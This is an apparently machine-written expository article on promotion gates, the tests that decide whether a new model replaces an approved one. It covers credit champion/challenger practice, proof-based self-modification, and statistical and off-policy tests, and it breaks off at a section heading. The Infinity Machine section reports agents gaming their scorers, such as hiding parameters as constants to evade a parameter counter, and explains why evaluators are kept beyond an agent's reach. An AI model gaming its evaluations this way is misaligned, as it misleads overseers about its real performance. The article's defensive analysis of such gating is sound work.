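# Testing a new model against the approved one before an autonomous system adopts it

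## How a system tries out a replacement for its own model

Many automated systems depend on a model, a piece of software that turns inputs into decisions or actions. A bank's model turns a loan application into a credit score, and a coding agent's model turns a bug report into a patch. Conditions change and better models appear, so the old model eventually needs replacing, and in an autonomous system a program may decide to replace it. A cautious system keeps using the approved model while it tries the new one where mistakes would do little damage, scores both on the same tasks, and switches only if the new one proves better.

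A *promotion gate* is the rule and test procedure that determines whether a new model replaces the approved one. It matters most when a system writes its own replacements, because the system can produce them faster than anyone can read them, and a bad one that passes may write the next.

### The working parts

The *incumbent* is the approved model now in use. A *proposer*, which may be a person, a program or another model, generates a *candidate* to replace it. The candidate can be new weights (the numbers inside a neural network), new code, a reworded prompt or a changed setting. The system runs the candidate in a test environment on an *evaluation set*, a fixed collection of tasks. It also runs the incumbent on the same tasks, because a candidate's score of 80 percent means little without the incumbent's score for comparison.

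Somebody has to write down the objectives before the candidate runs, or whoever reads the results can pick a measure on which the candidate happened to win. A promotion rule then determines from the two sets of scores whether to promote the candidate, reject it, or ask a person. The system also needs to keep a record of every change, the scores behind each decision, and the old versions. *Rollback*, the return to the previous incumbent after a promotion, requires a stored copy of that incumbent.

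A gate can err by adopting a candidate that is no better on the real task (a *false promotion*) or by rejecting one that is better. Rejecting every candidate would prevent false promotions but also any improvement, so every working gate trades one error against the other.

### Where the idea comes from

Lenders tested new models this way decades before anyone did so with language models. In credit scoring, the incumbent is called the "champion" and the candidate a "challenger". FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* traces the firm's own product for such tests, TRIAD, to the mid-1980s. Each challenger differs from the champion in some defined way, such as accepting more or less risk. Both run at the same time on real customers, with fewer than 10 percent going to the challenger, and a challenger with clear gains becomes the champion. FICO's *How to Get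 Started with Adaptive Control* adds that the software should assign cases at random and record which approach each case received. Without random assignment, the challenger might get the easier customers. FICO sells this software, which is a reason to be skeptical of its list of benefits, but the procedure is an ordinary controlled experiment. US bank supervisors use the same terms, as in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's 2007 *Glossary*.

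*PDx* (2025), a forecasting system for digital lending, scores the champion and its challengers every month on the most recent data from outside the training period. *The Challenger* (2025) examines when switching models is worth the cost, using data on 705,302 loans that the US platform Lending Club issued between 2014 and 2017. The incumbent model uses seven traditional facts about each applicant, and the challenger adds 20 banking features and the platform's own loan grade. The best time to switch depended on the costs and on how quickly performance improved as data came in. Sequential evaluation also did much better than the usual single test.

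Software engineers developed a similar practice for a different reason: they worried that a new release would work on the developer's machine but break on the customer's. They test each release in a series of environments. The last, called staging, copies the live system as closely as possible. Around 2005, Dan North and Jez Humble began installing the new version beside the live one, a method now called blue–green deployment. To roll back, engineers send traffic back to the old server.

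AI researchers wanted self-improving programs well before they had a way to check the improvements. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the history. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 got better with feedback, though its method of learning stayed fixed. In 1966 I. J. Good imagined machines that design more capable successors, but he left the mechanism open. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, rewrote its own rules of thumb but relied heavily on its user to throw out the unproductive ones. In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the survey, worked on a "success-story algorithm" that made rollback part of the learning rule, undoing self-modifications when long-term reward did not justify them. His later Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement.

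### Where the trial takes place

Four kinds of trial recur, and they differ in what they put at risk and in what anyone can learn from them.

| Setting | What it puts at risk | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| *Sandbox*: an isolated computing environment that limits what the candidate can reach | The machines inside, and whatever lies outside if the isolation fails | Whether the candidate runs, how it scores on prepared tasks, which files and tools it uses |
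| *Simulator*: a virtual copy of the task environment | Nothing in the real environment | The consequences of the candidate's actions, as far as the copy is faithful |
| *Shadow run*: live inputs, with outputs that nobody uses | The confidentiality of live data, and some computing capacity | What the candidate would have decided on today's cases |
| *Canary release*: a small share of real use, widened if results stay acceptable | The people and transactions in that share | What actually happened to them |

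A sandbox limits what a system can affect, and a simulator gives it an environment to act in, so a test may well put a simulator inside a sandbox. Games are easy to simulate, because the simulated game is the real game. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, could play each new network against the current one before adopting it. Simulation is harder in credit, where it projects results from past customers. FICO recommends it as a first filter, to decide whether a strategy should get a live trial.

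*AI-BAAM* (2025), a credit-scoring system for small Malaysian businesses, comes close to a shadow run. It periodically retrains challengers on the latest data and evaluates them in parallel with the live champion. When a challenger consistently does better, the software notifies bank officers, who review the results and promote the new model. But if the champion declines an applicant whom the challenger would have accepted, no loan is made, so there is no repayment record to show which model was right. Only releasing the challenger to real cases can provide that record.

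Testing a new model on real cases can take years. According to the OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a 2021 handbook from the supervisor of US national banks, many scoring models predict behaviour over 24 to 36 months. Waiting that long for a result may itself be unsafe, so banks construct early-warning benchmarks at 3, 6 or 9 months and extrapolate. A canary small enough to be safe can also easily be too small to show much about the new model. If 5 percent of loans normally go bad, a canary of 1,000 loans would usually contain anywhere from about 36 to 64 bad ones through chance alone.

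Rollback in live use restores the old model, sometimes within minutes, but it does not undo the loans already made using the new one.

### One candidate at a real gate

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with a gate simple enough to follow from end to end. The system runs language-model agents on problems whose answers a program can check, and it can also propose changes to itself. Ganesan is an independent researcher reporting on his own system, and only one candidate went through the full test, so the paper is a good illustration of the mechanism but weak evidence of how well it works.

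The design divides the system into a *genome* and a *kernel*. The genome holds the parts the system may change: prompts, tools, skills, and a playbook of advice that its agents consult. The kernel, which no agent can write to, holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the budget, the version history, and the gate.

Normally a "meta agent", Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reads the records of recent runs, looks for weaknesses and proposes one bounded edit. It includes a statement of the evidence, the root cause and the fixes it predicts. The kernel later compares those predictions with the score on each task, and it uses a meta agent less often if its predictions keep failing. Lessons that the system distils from its run records reach the same gate by a different route.

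The kernel compares files before it runs any tests. The edit may touch at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and every kernel file must be byte-for-byte identical. The limit of 12 keeps a change small enough for a person to read and leaves fewer possible causes to check when a score changes.

The system next compares the candidate's scores with the incumbent's on two groups of tasks. The held-in tasks were a parser for a common spreadsheet format, a route-planning problem and graph colouring. The held-out tasks were merging intervals and packing bins, which help detect an edit that improves results only on the first group. Neither average may fall more than 0.03 below the incumbent's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Language-model agents rarely score exactly the same twice, so a rule that forbade any drop would reject some sound candidates by chance. However, the allowance can also let through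 a candidate that really is slightly worse. The configuration also sets the minimum gain at zero, so a candidate that ties with the incumbent can pass. This gate is therefore closer to a test of *non-inferiority*, which requires evidence that the candidate is worse by no more than a stated margin, than to a test of improvement.

The candidate's cost may not exceed 1.5 times the incumbent's. An agent can often score higher by running more experiments, so without a cap a candidate could pass the gate just by spending more. The outcome of the one real case depended on this limit. The candidate was a playbook of four pieces of advice that the system had drawn from 16 earlier research runs. One was not to repeat searches already recorded in earlier notes. The test took 57 minutes and cost $8.22.

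| Check | Incumbent | Candidate | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-in score | 0.927 | 0.944 | at least 0.897 | met |
| Held-out score | 1.000 | 1.000 | at least 0.970 | met |
| Cost of the run | $2.72 | $5.50 | at most $4.08 | exceeded |

The cost ratio was 2.02, and the gate rejected the playbook. Ganesan remarks that whether a gain of 0.017 justifies twice the spending is a policy question for a human. Setting the cap decides that question in advance.

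Under the last condition, if a candidate gains more than 0.3, the kernel does not activate it and holds it for a person to inspect. A gain that large is more likely to come from a flaw in the scoring program than from a real improvement, because one small edit seldom makes an agent that much better, while a flaw can raise the score by any amount. Ganesan's agents produced examples while working on research problems. One group claimed to have cut a tiny neural network that adds numbers from five adjustable parameters to one, but had moved the other four into the program text as constants, where the parameter counter did not count them. In an astronomy task, a catalogue of claimed discoveries scored 94.5 under a lenient set of checks and 30.5 after the operator tightened them.

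However, a threshold on the size of the gain catches only large false gains. In a problem about quantum error-correcting codes, a scoring formula gave 0.8127 to an object that was not a valid code and 0.80 to the best confirmed code, a difference far below the threshold of 0.3. The threshold also could not have been reached in the test of the playbook, because the incumbent already averaged 0.927 and 1.000 and no candidate could have raised either average by more than 0.073.

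### Why the evaluator stays out of reach

Ganesan separates the genome from the kernel by a simple rule: the agent may change anything it has a legitimate reason to change, except what would let it change its own grade. If the scoring program were in the genome, the easiest way to raise the score would often be to edit that program, and a pass would provide no information about the agent. Even a good-faith edit that improved the scoring would leave the candidate and the incumbent scored by different standards.

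Read access can do as much damage as write access, because a proposer that sees the hidden tests can fit its candidate to them. The Infinity Machine therefore keeps scorers, hidden data and credentials out of the sandboxes where agents work, and the kernel logs the agents' tool calls itself instead of relying on their reports. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape the sandbox, but he did not search the logs systematically for one.

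Putting the evaluator out of reach protects it from tampering but doesn't fix an evaluator that was wrong from the start. In one later run, an agent set up a research task, separate from the self-modification gate, to sort 31 inputs with as few comparison steps as possible. The best known design uses 180. The agent entered the scoring range backwards, so a design with 186 steps scored 1.0, the 180-step record scored 0.455, and a 179-step design would have scored 0.364. The task passed the kernel's test on known cases because the test checked the values but not their direction. A second agent, whose job was to attack the scoring program, read the range as its author had intended and missed the error. No agent found a 179-step design, but if one had, the system would have recorded it as worse than the existing record.

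The division also has a drawback. The system cannot improve the kernel through the gate, so people have to improve it by other means. Ganesan reports that the most consequential changes to the system were his own, several of them to the kernel, and that every discovery came from the original, unmodified genome.

### What a pass would support

A pass could support three claims: that the candidate is better on these tests, that it is better on the real task, and that it is no worse on anything that matters. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, but people tend to read a pass as a single verdict.

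The playbook barely supports even the claim about the tests. The gate ran each task with only one random seed, and the gain of 0.017 is well below the gate's noise threshold of 0.03. If the held-in score is a plain average of three tasks, a change of 0.05 on one task would account for the whole gain. The held-out tasks could not have shown an improvement because the incumbent already had the maximum score on them.

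A solid gain on the tests can mean that a new model solves more problems, or only that it solves the same ones faster. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives an example of the second case, using a program that repairs small logical formulas. The program needed an average of 1,094 calls to the checker to find a repair that passed when it tried repairs blindly, and 10.42 when it used the errors the checker reported. Under a tight limit on calls, the second method would score far higher. Given enough time, though, both methods solve the same 2,187 problems, so the gain is only in speed, which may be all the operator wants.

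Test results support a claim about the real task only to the extent that the tests represent it. The Infinity Machine's gate is clearly weak in this respect, because it judged a playbook of advice about mathematical research by scores on parsing files and packing bins. It could have rejected good advice or accepted bad advice. Banks face a milder form of the problem, and the OCC insists that two models be compared on a sample that was not used to develop either one. Lu goes further, asking for fresh tasks on which both versions run, a limit on the chance of a wrong selection over the whole series of updates, and a separately justified allowance for the difference between test and deployment. A measured gain smaller than that allowance is not evidence that the new version will perform better in use.

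A gate can check only the items someone has listed, so no test can show that a candidate is no worse on *anything* that matters. The Infinity Machine's gate checked only the scores and cost. The OCC warns that a model can do well in aggregate and badly in a key segment, such as the marginal applicants for whom the score decides the outcome. It considers it prudent to commit in advance to performance bounds for each segment as well as for the whole. *AI-BAAM* shows a cruder protection, in which the old scorecard and the new model both rate each applicant and the more pessimistic rating stands. The new model then cannot approve anyone the old one would have rejected, but some good borrowers are turned away.

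Checking more segments makes a false alarm more likely. If a system checks a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent in 20 independent segments, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the candidate will fail at least one check about 64 percent of the time.

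## Proof and statistics for a single replacement

Test scores depend partly on luck, so any gate that relies on them will sometimes be wrong. A mathematical proof would remove luck from the decision. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite raises expected utility. The designer defines utility in advance with a formula, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The formula also accounts for the computation the machine uses, including the time it spends looking for proofs.

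### How the Gödel machine searches for a proof

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which is the first incumbent, and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms, statements it may assume without proof. These describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, whatever the designer knows about the environment, the rules of probability, the utility formula and the machine's own initial code. (A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own text.)

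The search tries small programs that write proofs. The time available doubles every round and is divided among the programs according to a prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. A program can add only axioms, observed facts about the machine's current state, and consequences of earlier steps to its proof, so a finished proof needs hardly any checking.

The proof has to show that switching now has higher expected utility than carrying on as before, which includes searching for other rewrites. The candidate therefore has to beat both the incumbent and the prospect of finding a better one later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is the best available relative to the utility formula and the initial proof searcher. He also gives a weaker version, in which the machine switches once it can prove that the change makes things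 no worse.

Some rewrites should be easy to justify. If the machine can double the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher, and installing the faster version takes almost no time, it can prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of installing the new version or keeping the old one.

### Why learned models rarely permit one

This section uses the example of a company that runs a coding agent to repair bugs. Someone proposes a new version. A proof that the new version will repair more bugs than the current one would need axioms describing which bugs customers will report, and would have to derive what the model does with each bug from its billions of weights. Nobody knows how to write those axioms or carry out that derivation.

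Schmidhuber answers the objection from uncertainty by adding the standard axioms of probability and proving statements about expected values. This handles uncertainty itself, as theorems about random processes routinely do. But the axioms must still contain enough true information about real bug reports for the theorem to follow, and a proof from false axioms would make the wrong rewrite look certain to be right. Schmidhuber also accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove within its time and memory. Some improvements have no proof at all, since every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as Gödel showed.

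In *SGM*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) call such proofs unattainable in noisy learning systems with very many parameters. They don't prove this, but their trials show how much noise a proof would have to account for. On an image-recognition benchmark, one change to the training recipe looked 2.9 points better after screening with four random seeds, but a confirmation test with 12 seeds and longer training overturned that result.

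Proof is much more practical when the property to be proved is exact. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules while running. One proposed change makes a number at the head of an expression act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The interpreter accepts the change only with a proof that existing programs keep their meaning, and Lean, a proof assistant with a small trusted core, checks the proof. The interpreter rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A language model can write both the change and the proof, because the check doesn't rely on trusting the author of either. The proof guarantees only that the change doesn't break existing programs, so somebody still has to decide whether the new feature is worth having.

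### Approving a successor that checks its own proofs

Another problem arises if the candidate would replace the proof checker itself. The old machine must then approve, in advance, decisions that its successor will base on proofs that don't exist yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents and found that a theorem by the logician Martin Löb poses an obstacle.

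*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies the problem using a simple agent. The agent has a safe default action and receives alternative suggestions from a component it doesn't fully trust. It takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in some formal theory T, that the suggested action has at least as much expected utility as the default. An outside observer can see that this agent never does worse than its default, as long as everything T proves is true.

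Suppose the suggested successor is built in the same way and also relies on T. To approve it by the observer's argument, the agent has to prove within T that everything T proves is true. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if P has a proof in T, then P is true", then T already proves P. So if T proved that conditional for every statement P, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, and the agent cannot use this argument to approve even a successor that is obviously as good as itself.

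One solution is for each successor to use a weaker theory. The agent can start with a theory that assumes everything proved in the next weaker one is true, and move to that weaker theory when it rewrites itself. If it starts seven levels up, it can rewrite itself seven times and then has to stop. Fallenstein and Soares also cite a more promising construction, an endless sequence of theories in which each one proves the next sound for a limited class of statements. The class includes claims that some checkable condition holds at every future time, such as that the AI has not destroyed the world. An agent that needs only such statements can keep rewriting itself indefinitely.

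Adding the missing trust as an assumption is worse than doing without it. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that it can wait, because its successor will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

Schmidhuber argued that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it would be extremely difficult for an agent very like his to obtain such a proof when its default behaviour also relies on proofs, though they don't dispute that the proof would be enough.

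Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch results in which an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The results assume that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on how it decides. One result also assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against each other, which they admit comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself. According to Fallenstein and Soares, an earlier probabilistic system ran into the problem of the unpressed button in almost the same form.

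Most practical gates avoid the whole difficulty by never letting a candidate replace its judge, as in the Infinity Machine with its kernel.

### The paired sign test

A statistical gate allows some chance of a false promotion but keeps it below a stated level. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate each attempt the same 2,000 bug reports. Both succeed or both fail on 1,800 of them. Of the other 200, the candidate alone succeeds on 115 and the incumbent alone on 85. The candidate therefore succeeds on 30 more bug reports than the incumbent, a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

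The *paired sign test* sets aside the 1,800 tasks with equal results because they don't show which agent is better. If the two agents were equally good, each of the other 200 tasks would be like a fair coin toss. The test calculates the probability of getting 115 or more heads in 200 tosses, which is about 0.02, or 1 in 50. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this test in a gate for self-improving agents. The rule also covers a worse candidate, which would win fewer than half of the differing tasks and so pass less often than an equal one.

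A paired comparison measures the difference between two agents much more precisely with the same number of tasks. Suppose the incumbent solved 1,200 of 2,000 reports and the candidate solved 1,230, a gain of 1.5 points. If the company had tested them on two separate sets of 2,000 reports, the standard error of the difference would also have been about 1.5 points, and the p-value would have been about 0.17. Testing both on the same reports reduces the standard error to about 0.7 points, because neither agent can benefit from an easier set.

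A p-value of 0.02 doesn't mean the candidate has a 2 percent chance of being no better than the incumbent, because that chance also depends on how often the proposer produces real improvements. With 200 differing tasks, a candidate needs at least 113 wins to pass a test at the 5 percent level. Suppose one candidate in ten is better and wins 57.5 percent of differing tasks on average, while the other nine are exactly as good as the incumbent. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 64 of the 100 better ones would pass, along with about 35 of the 900 equal ones. More than a third of the promotions would be false, even though each equal candidate had less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

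The test needs three assumptions:

- **The tasks are independent draws from the real work.** If the 2,000 reports are really 200 bugs in ten slightly different wordings, there is far less evidence than the count suggests.
- **Nobody built or chose the candidate with knowledge of its results on these tasks.**
- **The company fixed the number of tasks in advance.** It may not keep adding tasks until the result looks good.

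The test also counts every task equally. If the 85 lost repairs were to payment systems and the 115 gained were to button colours, the company would be worse off.

Sun and colleagues derive the smallest gain that their gate can reliably detect, √(2dL/n). Here n is the number of tasks, d is the share on which the two agents differ, and L is the logarithm of 2/δ, where δ is the error allowed for this comparison. The 2 in 2/δ is there because they use half the allowed error for a lower limit on the size of the gain. If the company allows a full 5 percent error for this one candidate, with n at 2,000 and d at 0.1, the smallest detectable gain is about 1.9 points. So the gain of 1.5 points was too small for the gate to detect reliably, and detecting a gain half as large would take four times as many tasks.

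### Testing by betting

Running every task is wasteful if the answer is clear after 50. But if a company checks the sign test as results come in and stops the first time it passes, the test is more likely to pass by chance. Checking a two-sided 5 percent test at five evenly spaced points raises its false positive rate to about 14 percent.

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, an independent researcher, proposes a gate that allows a look after every task. It treats the test as a series of bets on the candidate. An imaginary gambler starts with wealth E = 1 and bets a fixed fraction λ of it on each task where the results differ. If the candidate wins, w is 1, and if the incumbent wins, w is 0. After each differing task the gate updates the wealth:

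E becomes E × (1 + λ(2w − 1))

With the default λ of 0.5, each win multiplies the wealth E by 1.5 and each loss halves it. The gate promotes the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the error it allows. The default α is 0.05, so the threshold is 20. Eight straight wins at the start would be enough, since 1.5 to the eighth power is about 25.6. If the tasks run out first, the gate keeps the incumbent.

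The guarantee holds because nobody can expect to make money from fair bets. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the gambler's average wealth never rises above 1, whenever he stops. If he could reach 20 more than one time in 20, he could stop there each time and average more than 1, which is impossible. This result, Ville's inequality, limits the chance of *ever* reaching 20 to 5 percent, so checking after every task doesn't push the error rate above that limit. It applies to one candidate at a time, and a long series of candidates needs further protection. It also assumes that a candidate that is no better never has more than an even chance of winning the next task on which the two models differ, whatever the earlier results.

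In the coding-agent comparison, with λ at its default of 0.5, the candidate's 115 wins and 85 losses bring the wealth to 1.5¹¹⁵ × 0.5⁸⁵, or about 0.000005. The wealth fell even though the candidate won more often than it lost, because one win and one loss together multiply it by 0.75. At this λ, wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than about 63 percent of the differing tasks, and this candidate won 57.5 percent.

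The order of the results also matters, because the gate would have promoted the candidate if E had reached 20 at any point, for instance after a lucky start. But for a candidate with a true win rate of 57.5 percent, the chance of E ever reaching 20 is at most about 28 percent, even with unlimited tasks. The fixed sign test would pass the same candidate about 64 percent of the time with 200 differing tasks.

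A smaller bet suits a small gain. With λ at 0.15, the final wealth is about 9.6, which is still short of 20. No other constant bet would have finished higher, because 0.15 is the best choice when the candidate wins 57.5 percent of the time. The company has to choose λ before it knows that percentage.

This shortfall comes from allowing the test to stop at any time. A final wealth of 9.6 is roughly as strong as a p-value of 0.10, whereas the sign test on the same data gives 0.02. At the same win rate, the bet of 0.15 would need about 265 differing tasks to reach 20, or about 2,650 tasks in all. But a candidate that wins 90 percent of differing tasks would typically pass after about ten of them, even at the default λ. ZayxShawn acknowledges the shortfall and advises against the gate where real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than adopting a dud.

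Wu and colleagues also use betting, but with λ fixed at 1. This can work when each comparison produces a small difference in a graded score. On pass/fail tasks, the first loss would take all the gambler's money, so the candidate could never pass the test.

Two alternatives to the sign test give general limits on the average gain. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit that depends only on the number of tasks and the range of possible scores. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses how much the scores vary, which helps here because nine tasks in ten show no difference. Both hold for graded scores of any distribution within the range, but both require a much larger gain than the sign test does.

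| Rule, at the 5 percent level | What promotion requires | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Paired sign test | 113 wins out of 200 | 115 wins, promoted |
| Betting with λ = 0.15 | E of 20 at some point (118 wins if judged at the end) | E finishes at 9.6 |
| Betting with λ = 0.5 | E of 20 at some point (129 wins if judged at the end) | E finishes at 0.000005 |
| Empirical Bernstein limit | A gain above about 3.2 points | 1.5 points, rejected |
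| Hoeffding limit | A gain above about 5.5 points | 1.5 points, rejected |

Each of these rules is valid on its own, but a company that tried several and reported the one that passed would be cheating, so it has to pick one before the test. If it's going to run all 2,000 tasks anyway, the sign test is clearly the best choice for pass/fail results.

### Better, no worse, and no failures seen

The tests so far are for *superiority*, meaning evidence that the true gain is above zero. Sometimes a company only needs the candidate to match the old model, for example because the candidate costs half as much to run or the supplier is withdrawing the old one. The company can then test for non-inferiority instead.

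The gate calculates a lower limit for the true gain and compares it with the permitted loss, or margin. For the coding agents, the one-sided 95 percent lower limit is about 0.3 points. This is above zero, so the candidate passes as superior and therefore as non-inferior for any margin.

Suppose instead the 200 differing tasks had split 100 to 100. The measured gain would be zero and the lower limit about −1.2 points, so the tied candidate would pass with a margin of 2 points but fail with a margin of 1. With only 200 tasks in total and the 20 differing tasks split 10 to 10, the lower limit would be about −3.7 points. "We found no significant difference" may therefore mean just that the test was too small to find one. The Infinity Machine's allowance of 0.03 has this weakness because its gate compares the measured averages without accounting for their uncertainty.

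The margin should depend on how much harm a loss in performance would do, and someone has to set it before seeing the scores. It covers only one replacement. If a gate permits a loss of 1 point each time and always compares the candidate with the latest approved model, the system could lose 10 points over ten replacements, even though each one stayed within the margin. Comparing each candidate with the original model as well would catch this cumulative loss.

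Rare disasters need a different calculation, because usually neither agent causes one during the test. Suppose the candidate completed all 2,000 tasks without deleting a customer's files. If its true probability of deleting files on each task is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/2,000. In general, no failures in n trials gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, which is known as the *rule of three*.

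Here the limit is 0.15 percent. An agent that handled a million bugs a year could delete files 1,500 times and still be consistent with the test. The company would need 300,000 clean trials to lower the limit to one in 100,000. The limit is much higher for a small group of tasks. If only 60 of the 2,000 reports involved databases, a clean record on those is consistent with a failure rate as high as 5 percent.

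The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that somebody would have noticed a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n. If neither the candidate nor the incumbent has failed, the candidate's record doesn't show that it is safer.

### Judging a candidate from the incumbent's logs

Some companies can't run the candidate before deciding, because a wrong action may be too dangerous or there may be no good simulator. They usually have a log of the situations the incumbent faced, what it did and how things turned out, but the log shows the results of the incumbent's choices, not the candidate's.

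*Importance weighting* corrects for this when the incumbent chooses partly at random. Suppose that for each bug the incumbent makes a quick patch with probability 0.9 and rewrites the whole function with probability 0.1, while the candidate would always rewrite. The method weights each logged case by the candidate's probability of taking the logged action, divided by the incumbent's. Every rewrite gets a weight of 1/0.1, or 10, and every quick patch gets 0. If the log of 2,000 cases includes 200 rewrites and 120 of them worked, the estimated success rate for the candidate is 10 × 120 / 2,000, or 60 percent.

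The estimate is right on average but imprecise, because only 200 of the 2,000 cases count. Its standard error is about 5.3 points, compared with 1.1 for a direct trial on 2,000 tasks. Sequences of decisions are much harder to evaluate this way. If a repair took five such choices, the incumbent would choose to rewrite all five times in only one case in 100,000. The log would probably contain no examples, so the estimate would be zero.

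The method requires an accurate record of the incumbent's probabilities, and the incumbent must sometimes take every action the candidate might take. Many systems don't meet the second requirement. For example, if a lender always declines certain applicants, it has no repayment records for them, and no weighting can supply those records. The recorded probabilities are also inaccurate if staff override some decisions for reasons that aren't logged. The kinds of cases must stay the same too, because last year's log has no evidence of how the candidate will handle a new kind of bug.

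*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns this estimate into a promotion gate. It uses one part of the log to choose a promising candidate and the other to calculate a lower limit for its performance. The gate returns the candidate only if that limit is above the required level, such as the incumbent's performance, and otherwise reports no solution. In the example, the 95 percent lower limit is about 51 percent by the usual approximation, so the gate would keep an incumbent that succeeds 55 percent of the time, even though the candidate's estimated success rate is 60 percent.

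Dividing the log is essential, because a candidate chosen for its results on some data will look too good on that data. The guarantee also depends on independent records and bounded rewards. Strict limits can require enormous logs when the weights are large, so the paper also considers limits based on Student's t-test and on resampling the data, which need far fewer records but are only approximate.

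*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) uses the log to limit what the candidate may change. The method counts how many times each action appears in each situation. The candidate must take an action with the same probability as the incumbent unless that count reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 20, for example, the new coding agent could switch to rewriting functions for most bugs. If the log had only four rewrites of database code, though, the agent would have to keep rewriting database code at the incumbent's rate of 10 percent.

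The guarantee is a form of non-inferiority, meaning that with high probability the new policy is worse than the old one by at most a calculated margin. A higher threshold makes the margin smaller but leaves less room for improvement. The proof assumes a finite list of situations and actions, and that the current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. Neither is true of an agent that reads free text, where almost every situation is new and the method has to estimate the counts from similar ones. The method also can't discover actions the incumbent never tried. If the incumbent always does the same thing in the same situation, no alternative reaches the threshold, and the method returns the incumbent unchanged.

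## Guarantees over a long series of replacements

A self-improving system uses its gate many times, so small chances of error add up. Suppose the company's proposer writes eight new versions of the coding agent in each of 200 rounds, and none of the 1,600 versions is better than the agent in use. If each has a 5 percent chance of passing, about 80 will pass. The betting rule in PACE limits the chance of error for each candidate but not over the whole series, as ZayxShawn acknowledges.

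### Three sources of false promotion

Sun and colleagues separate three sources of false promotion, which need different remedies.

*Within-round selection* occurs when a gate tests several candidates and keeps the best. Suppose eight candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent, and each differs from it on 200 of the 2,000 bug reports. Luck alone will make the highest scorer look about 1 point better. If each has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing is about 34 percent. Both figures assume the candidates' results are independent. The company can divide the allowed error by eight, or it can pick the best candidate on separate development tasks and test only that one.

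*Repeated testing* has the same effect over time. If each round tests one candidate that is only as good as the approved model, the chance of at least one false promotion in 50 rounds is about 92 percent. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of tests. For 1,600 tests, 5 percent becomes about 0.003 percent each, and a candidate needs 129 wins out of 200 differing tasks instead of 113. This correction requires the company to know the number of tests in advance, which is impossible in an open-ended run. The company can instead give each test a share of the allowed error, with shares that shrink quickly enough that their sum never exceeds 1, such as 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on.

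*Adaptive dependence* arises only when the company reuses the same bug reports, whereas the previous two problems would arise even if it collected new ones for every round. Suppose a proposer makes 100 small changes to the agent, none of which has any real effect, and sees the score of each. About 50 will beat the incumbent by luck, on average by 0.8 standard errors. The proposer then combines those 50 changes into one candidate. If their measured effects add up, the candidate's apparent gain on the same reports is 40 times the standard error of a single change. The candidate's own standard error is only about 7 times that of a single change, so it looks better than the incumbent by more than five of its own standard errors.

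The p-value would be about 1 in 100 million. A Bonferroni correction for the 101 tests would require only 1 in 2,000, so the candidate would pass easily even though it is no better than the incumbent. The correction fails because it is valid only if the candidate was not built using results on these tasks. The gain would disappear on new bug reports.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Statisticians worked on this problem before it arose in self-improving agents. Sun and colleagues point to two advances, both from 2015. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues devised a *reusable holdout*, an evaluation set that can be used to answer a long series of questions even when each question depends on earlier answers. One version uses differential privacy, which adds enough noise to the answers that no single task affects them much. The proposer therefore learns almost nothing about any particular bug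 report and can't tailor a candidate to it. Another version limits the description length of the answers, so that only a small number of answer sequences are possible.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt applied a similar idea to machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and watch a public leaderboard. Their method, the *Ladder*, releases a score only when a submission improves significantly. An entrant who tries 100 useless changes will usually see no new score, so they can't tell which changes were lucky.

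The candidate built from 100 useless changes is close to a worst case. Sun and colleagues cite several studies, including one from 2026 on AI research agents, in which reusing a benchmark caused less overfitting than the theory allows. Still, an operator who wants a guarantee that holds for any proposer has to plan for the worst case.

### Dividing an error budget over the rounds

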